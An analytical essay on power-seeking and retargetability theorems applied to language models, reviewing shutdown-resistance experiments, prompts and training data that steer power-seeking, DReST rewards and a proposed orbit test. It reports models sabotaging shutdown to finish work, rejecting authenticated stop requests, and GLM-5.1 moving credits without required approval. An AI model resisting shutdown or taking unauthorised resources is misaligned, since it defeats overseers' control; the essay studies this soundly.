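Comparisons based on "most" can give different results in different orbits, and they can also form a cycle within a single orbit, as the earlier example with options X, Y and Z showed. A reader who writes as paulom supplied that example as a matrix of scores. We can interpret its rows as three plans for Pac-Man and each entry as a probability in sixths. Plan X, for example, leads to the ghost with probability 1/6, the cherry with 2/6 and the apple with 3/6.

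| Plan | Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Z | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

Suppose one outcome is worth 10 and the other two are worth nothing. There are three such utility functions, one for each column, and they form a single orbit. A plan's expected utility is 10/6 times its entry in the column for the outcome worth 10.

Each comparison still comes out two to one, with X better than Y, Y better than Z and Z better than X. A Boltzmann chooser has the same cycle in its choice probabilities at every temperature, because it always gives a better plan a higher probability.

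Retargetability is also circular here. Only the utility function that values the ghost favours Y over X. Swapping the ghost's utility with either fruit's makes X better, and the two swaps give different results, so the comparison is 2-retargetable from Y to X. In the same way, the other comparisons are 2-retargetable from Z to Y and from X to Z.

Claims about what most parameters favour can't always be chained together. Suppose most parameters favour survival over shutdown, and most favour gathering resources over merely surviving. It doesn't follow that most favour gathering resources over shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli prove only a limited form of transitivity. If most parameters favour B over A, the relation still holds when B's score is raised, or A's lowered, under some or all parameters.

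### Adding up scores over an orbit

We can instead compare total scores, as paulom proposed. B then beats A with ratio n if, in every orbit, B's total is at least n times A's, excluding parameters on which they tie. In the matrix, all the totals are 6, so the three plans rank equally. With n = 1, excluding ties makes no difference, because a tied parameter adds the same amount to both totals. We are then comparing two numbers in each orbit, so the comparisons can't form a cycle.

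Under the stricter retargetability condition, permuting a parameter that favours A gives one that favours B by at least as much. If we pair each parameter that favours A with its permuted version, B's lead in each pair at least offsets A's. The remaining parameters favour B or are tied, so B's total is at least as large as A's.

The rule that picks the ghost with certainty when it is worth 10, and 49% of the time otherwise, fails this condition. The ghost leads the fruits by 100 percentage points when it is worth 10, but after a swap the fruits lead by only 2. Over the six utility functions, the ghost's probabilities add up to 3.96 and the fruits' to 2.04, so the ghost has the higher total even though the fruits are more likely to be picked under four of the six.

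EU-determined rules meet the condition if they meet the main theorem's conditions. Each copy of A has the same total probability over an orbit as A, so if B contains n copies of A that don't overlap, B's total is at least n times A's. At the junction, the totals are 4 for the fruits and 2 for the ghost. At first, paulom suspected that many or all of the main results already had this form, but later warned that some might be harder to translate than the result for optimal choice.

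The warning was needed because the original relation is guaranteed to be transitive only for functions that take just the values 0 and 1, such as whether a set contains an optimal option. With such a function, B scores higher than A under a parameter only if B scores 1 and A scores 0. Adding the parameters under which both score 1 to each side of the count gives a comparison between the total number of parameters under which B scores 1 and the total under which A does. This proves the case n = 1, and a similar calculation covers larger n. In the matrix, a maximiser chooses Y if the ghost is valuable, Z if the cherry is and X if the apple is, so each plan is chosen once and the circle disappears.

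In the essay *Natural Abstraction*, paulom uses orbit totals to study which information different agents would choose to keep when they can't keep all of it. The essay includes a proof that B's total is at least A's in every orbit exactly when B's average score is at least A's under every symmetric distribution, because a symmetric distribution gives all the members of an orbit equal weight.

*Natural Abstraction* also allows distributions with less symmetry. For example, a maximiser at the junction is at least as likely to survive as to die if swapping the ghost's and cherry's utilities leaves the distribution unchanged. If the ghost and the cherry each have the highest utility with probability 0.45 and the apple with probability 0.1, the agent survives 55% of the time. The conclusion can therefore hold even when we know a good deal about what a designer thinks of apples. But a designer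 who deliberately ranks death above both fruits breaks this weaker symmetry too.

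## Language models and other current systems

A designer who wants Pac-Man to die can give the ghost the highest utility. Nobody can do this directly to a language model, because it contains no list of outcomes with a number beside each. Developers train this kind of neural network first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. People direct it with words, examples and rewards, so we need to decide which of these to rearrange before applying the counting theorem.

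### What could play the role of the utility function

The *prompt* is the text a model receives before it responds. Shuffling the words of a prompt gives nonsense, so Θ has to be a family of prompts with fixed wording and interchangeable parts. For example, a prompt could offer 10 points for one result, 5 for another and 0 for a third, and rearranging the numbers would give six prompts. The options are the results the model can bring about with its tools. Swapping goals swaps outcomes if the model chooses whichever result is worth 10 points.

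*Fine-tuning data* is a set of example conversations that developers use to train an existing model a little further. If we replace one of the assistant's results with a different one throughout the examples, a model that imitates them should produce the new result as often as it would have produced the old one.

Some developers also write a *specification of character*, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, and train the model to conform to it. Permutations are harder to define here, because a clause such as "stop when an authorised person asks you to" applies whatever the task is and does not assign values to outcomes that we could swap. A developer could reverse the clause and retrain the model, but that would be a single swap between stopping and carrying on, however many things the model could do if it carried on.

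The reward in reinforcement learning fits the training criterion most directly. We swap the rewards for two outcomes, retrain, and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

Whether a language model is retargetable can depend on which of these inputs is varied. Suppose a developer trains a model to stop whenever an authorised person asks. Changing the task in the prompt doesn't affect whether the model stops, so with prompts as parameters it is no more retargetable than the agent that always goes left. But the training process may be easy to redirect, since the developer could have rewarded the model for carrying on instead.

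### One shutdown, four sets of instructions

The experiments in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) change little except the prompt. They are based on a test by Palisade Research, which had reported that some models sabotage a shutdown to finish their work. In the test, a model solves maths problems and requests each one with a command. After its third request, it sees a message that the next request will shut down the machine. If the model makes that request, it can no longer submit its answers.

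The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro made the request immediately, over 1,000 runs for each version of the instructions.

| Instructions | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems | 7% |
| The same, with a warning that a shutdown message may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |

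OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last two versions. The measure is strict, so the 93% of runs that failed it in the first row include many in which the model tried to submit its answers early or save its results.

Changing the instructions clearly redirects the model from carrying on to shutting down. But the change isn't a full swap, because the first version doesn't specify whether the maths or the shutdown matters more, while the third gives the shutdown priority. A full swap would also need a version that explicitly gives the maths priority. Even then, there would be only two results to exchange, so counting them could not show that a larger set of outcomes is favoured.

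Google DeepMind also ran a control in which the shutdown message came after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time. The team concluded that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance better than a survival drive does. A reader objected that the resistance was still instrumental convergence, since the model avoided shutdown in order to finish its task, and clear instructions merely outweighed that reason. A team member replied by distinguishing narrow convergence, where a model protects its current task, from a general tendency to preserve itself that training might produce. He thought narrow convergence and obedience to instructions together explained all the results.

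The retargetability account requires only the narrow kind, since a maximiser at the junction doesn't value survival for its own sake either. The control fits this account well, but the model had the same goal in every run, to finish the maths, so the experiment doesn't show what it would do under most goals.

Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, but some resistance remained. When Google DeepMind tested Palisade's wording in its own environment, it reduced resistance less than Google DeepMind's wording did. Two prompts with nearly the same meaning can produce different behaviour. This is awkward for the theorem because it makes the wording part of the parameter. A permutation that changes the ranking of outcomes may also change how clearly the prompt expresses that ranking.

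### The same request in 150 different tasks

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) kept the shutdown requests fixed and varied the task. They took recordings of agents at work, cut them off at ten points per task, inserted a request to stop, and observed what a model did next. They used 50 tasks from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (repairing software), Terminal-Bench 2 (work on a command line) and SWE-chat (sessions with real developers). Testing seven models with six requests at each point gave 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from a trusted operator.

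Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench, but its rate on SWE-bench was 0.9%.

An agent that cared only about its task would have carried on wherever work remained. We can treat each task as one parameter to compare the models with such an agent. Qwen carried on more than half the time in at most 11 of the 50 Terminal-Bench tasks, since 12 would have put its overall rate above 12%, and every other model's limit is lower. The large majority of these parameters therefore favour shutdown, the smaller option. The tasks do not form an orbit, because no task is a rearrangement of another and none gives any value to being switched off. But the result does show a strong built-in preference for obeying a request to stop, which outweighs nearly all the goals that the models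 received.

This preference depends on trust. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 11.7% to 47.5%, and that of Anthropic's Fable 5 from zero to 23.0%. They also hid a shutdown request, which the models should have ignored, in files and query results that the models read during a task. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen in none.

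A model may therefore refuse to stop for reasons other than its goal. On Terminal-Bench, 38.6% of the non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious, while 22.0% put the task first. A second model labeled the responses by their stated reasons, which may not be what caused the non-compliance. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) found similar doubts when seven models administered a Linux computer. During the work, the model received an alert with the correct security code and an instruction to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected between 60% and 70% of these alerts, saying that an attacker could have stolen the code. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and asked for a signed message instead.

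### Prompts that name the behaviour

Much larger effects appear when the prompt asks for power-seeking or forbids it. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) added one of two short endings to each of 76 scenarios about evading shutdown, copying oneself, avoiding monitoring and similar behaviour. One ending encouraged the model to preserve its ability to act until it had finished, and the other forbade deception, replication and resistance to shutdown. A judge model decided whether each response proposed or endorsed such behaviour. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 Instruct, the rate was 81.69% with the first ending and 2.82% with the second. These figures correspond to 58 and 2 responses out of 71, so five scenarios seem to be missing from the count.

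Azarm and colleagues saw a similar contrast. Their judge flagged power-seeking in 1.82% of ordinary tasks. When they explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges and to persist despite termination signals, the judge flagged all 40 runs. (A run contains ten tasks, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable.) Threatening to terminate a model if it passed too few tests did not raise the rate, which was 1.00% with the threat and 2.00% without it. Under the threat, Opus 4.6 often went back to repair tasks it had failed earlier, and wrote openly that it was trying to get above the pass mark. This is self-preservation of a sort, although the model was doing its assigned work.

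These results show that prompts can greatly change a model's behavior in both directions, but they have little bearing on the theorem's main claim. That claim concerns goals that don't mention power, such as the cherry and the apple, and that require survival only as a means. An instruction to stay in operation makes survival itself the goal. If that instruction leads a model to survive and the opposite one leads it to accept shutdown, there is one instruction for each result, however many outcomes survival makes available. Hoscilowicz also didn't test a version without an ending, so his figures don't show what the models do by default.

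His comparison between kinds of model is more informative. A *base* model is trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. The 30-billion-parameter base model moved from 60.00% to 25.35%, a gap of about 35 percentage points. The gap for the Instruct version was 79 points. Training a model to be useful therefore made it easier to redirect, as Turner and Tadepalli would expect. The results give less support to their conjecture that more capable systems are more retargetable. Going from 4 to 30 billion parameters widened the gap for the Instruct model but narrowed it for the base model and for a version that reasons at length before it responds.

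### Fine-tuning data with hidden effects

It can be hard to tell which entries in fine-tuning data we should swap. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched automatically for data sets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in an unrelated way. Each contained about 150 questions and answers. In one of their methods, a language model wrote descriptions of possible data sets, and other programs turned these into examples and fine-tuned a small model on them. The search kept and modified the descriptions that worked best. Stronger models then scored the results again, to catch data sets that the first judge had scored too highly.

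The search produced 6,575 data sets for eight behaviours, one of which was resisting shutdown. Many of the data sets also induced these behaviours in other models, including larger ones. When machine-learning researchers read a sample of 64 data sets and predicted a behaviour that the data would induce, they were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right in 86%.

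This weakens the premise, in the argument from deliberate choice, that developers know roughly what their choice of parameter will do. It also makes the orbit of a data set hard to define, because behaviour depends on features of the data that don't obviously correspond to outcomes. For example, training on examples that never mention shutdown can change how a model responds to shutdown, but we can't swap "shutdown" with another outcome in text that doesn't mention it.

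Ye and colleagues selected the 6,575 data sets because they increased power-seeking, so their number doesn't show how often ordinary data would do the same. The standard was also lower than the theorem's. A data set qualified if it raised the behaviour above the model's normal range and at least three test responses showed it. A model that had rarely resisted shutdown could meet this standard and still comply most of the time, in which case its parameter would still favour shutdown.

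### A reward that ignores the length of life

Reward experiments are rarer, but one design is easy to compare with the earlier decision rules. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who train agents in grid worlds, which are simple environments made of squares. They use Discounted Reward for Same-Length Histories (DReST), which rewards an agent for doing well at its task but gives it less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length of life. An agent gets the most reward by varying the length at random and doing its task as well as it can in each life. Cullen and colleagues report that their agents come close to this.

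Suppose Pac-Man's life ends early if he meets the ghost, and at the same later time whichever fruit he takes. Under each of the six utility functions, an agent that follows this pattern perfectly goes left and dies half the time, and otherwise goes right and takes the more valuable fruit. Its average probability of death is one half, compared with one third for the EU-determined rules, because it groups outcomes by length before it considers their utilities. Exchanging the values of the cherry and the apple still changes which fruit it takes.

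In this idealised form, the agent is retargetable among outcomes that take equally long, but not between running for a short time and running for a long time. This is close to what a developer would want from a useful machine that doesn't resist being switched off. The evidence so far comes from small grid worlds, and training a language model in the same way could fail for reasons that don't arise there.

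### Why a single incident does not test the theorem

In one test from *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), the language model GLM-5.1 had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. The official ways of getting more money didn't work, so the model transferred 500 credits from another team without the approval that company policy required. If a model had done this in a real company, it would be a clear case of an AI system acquiring resources without authorisation, and people might well cite it as confirmation of the power-seeking theorems.

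A single incident of power-seeking by a language model would not confirm the theorem, because the theorem compares the members of an orbit and the incident involves only one. Goals that lead to power-seeking could outnumber those that don't by a thousand to one, or the reverse, and either would be compatible with the incident. We also wouldn't know whether the goal affected the behavior, since the model might use any transfer tool available to it, whatever its task. Collecting more incidents doesn't solve this, because people report the cases in which something went wrong, and we would also need to know about the goals that led to nothing unusual. An incident can still show that a safeguard failed, which may be more urgent than the ratio.

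Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave ten models seven tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. Each task had eight matched versions, and each model ran every version three times, for 210 runs per version. In the basic version, models took the forbidden shortcut in 4 runs. When the official procedure could not succeed, they took the shortcut in 37 runs. Stressing that success was critical made no difference.

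Two other versions allowed the shortcut. Models took it in 17 runs when it was useful and in one when it was useless (counts calculated from the differences between versions that the paper reports). This is good evidence that models take such shortcuts partly because they help. The theory depends on this link between a goal and the means to it. But the goal was the same throughout each task, so the comparison doesn't show what swapping one goal for another would do. Even when only the shortcut could succeed, models didn't take it in 173 of 210 runs. In the budget task, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the work unfinished.

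### An orbit test

The closest existing experiment is in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well the language model GPT-OSS-20B could reach a goal square in grid mazes of varying size and difficulty. Reflecting a maze, rotating it, or swapping its start and goal made no statistically significant difference to the model's performance. This resembles the first step in the proof for EU-determined rules, where relabelling the options and the goal together changes nothing.

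The match is only approximate, since equal performance does not imply equal probabilities for every choice, and a difference can exist without being significant. Arghal and colleagues also found a built-in preference for keys when they placed one in some mazes that had no door to open. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained the key, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It may have learned from ordinary text and games that keys are worth having.

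A real test of the theorem would swap values between outcomes that require the agent to survive and outcomes that don't. Suppose an agent works on a computer that will switch off at noon unless the agent postpones the shutdown, which it is allowed to do. The prompt lists three results, only one of which can be true at the end of the day: the computer went off at noon, report 1 is finished, or report 2 is finished. Each report takes until evening. The prompt gives one result 10 points, another 5 and the third 0, without mentioning that the reports require the computer to stay on. The six ways of assigning the points form one orbit. We then count how many of them make the agent more likely to finish a report than to let the computer go off.

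Some possible patterns are easy to tell apart:

| What the agent does | Probability of going off when this is worth 10, 5, 0 | Staying on / going off / tied |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues the result worth 10 | 1, 0, 0 | 4 / 2 / 0 |
| Always lets the computer go off | 1, 1, 1 | 0 / 6 / 0 |
| Always keeps it on | 0, 0, 0 | 6 / 0 / 0 |
| Ignores how long it runs | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 / 0 / 6 |

The agents in the first and third rows both stay on under most assignments, but only the first does so because its goal can redirect it. The third would have something like a survival drive. Most existing shutdown tests can't distinguish the two agents because the tests never make shutdown the most valuable result.

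The agent must be able to produce each result when only that result earns points. Otherwise, the experiment would measure incompetence, as with DQN in Montezuma's Revenge. The experimenter should vary the wording and the order of the list, given how much wording mattered in the maths experiment. A second version could forbid the agent to postpone the shutdown, to measure how much of the effect remains despite its training to obey. The experimenter should also try other orbits, such as that of 10, 9 and 0, and report each one separately.

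One orbit has six assignments, so 100 runs of each would take 600 runs. The standard error of a probability near one half would be 5 percentage points, so a small lead would count as a tie. A test with four reports could check whether more outcomes produce a larger ratio. It would have 120 assignments, and an agent that always pursues the highest number would stay on under 96 of them and turn off under 24. Twenty runs of each would total 2,400, fewer than the 2,800 tasks in *SysAdmin*.

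The same design works for training. The experimenter would use the points as rewards instead of putting them in the prompt, train a separate copy of the model on each assignment, and observe all the copies in a situation that none of them had seen. Training six copies of a small model is feasible, since Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a small model thousands of times. This version would show whether swapping rewards redirects what a model pursues after training, which the prompt version can't show.

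### How five kinds of system compare

The condition is most plausible for planners that search over outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli point out that a program could find the best final screen of a game by searching every sequence of actions, and they expect powerful planners in general to be redirectable if those planners reliably find high-scoring results. A planner with limited time considers only some outcomes, so the count applies only to those. The count can then favour shutdown if the planner overlooks most of the outcomes that survival makes possible.

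Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning are the hardest to classify. The reward shapes them during training and a prompt directs them afterwards, so evidence that a prompt changes their behavior doesn't show that a different reward would have changed it. In the table, "the condition" means retargetability from accepting shutdown to staying in operation.

| System | Parameter | Evidence of redirection | Built-in preference | How plausible the condition is |
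|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planners that search over outcomes | Utility or score | Proof for EU-determined rules with suitable symmetry | Outcomes that the search finds early or easily | High, for outcomes that the search covers |
| Goal-conditioned agents | The goal given as an input | Mhammedi and Cohan's robot hand reached changing targets in 95% of trials | Goals similar to those in training | High within the trained range, unknown for shutdown |
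| Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning | Reward during training | Indirect: DReST changes how grid-world agents treat the length of life | Habits from earlier training, and whatever exploration never reaches | Moderate where training covers both outcomes, otherwise unknown |
| Prompted assistants | Goal or instructions in the prompt | Compliance from 7% to 100% in Google DeepMind's test | Obeying requests to stop that they trust | High for ordinary tasks, low when a trusted operator asks them to stop |
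| Pure imitators | Demonstrations | By definition for the data; prompts moved base models less than Instruct models in Hoscilowicz's test | Whatever the demonstrators usually do | High if rearranged demonstrations are realistic inputs, which they seldom are |
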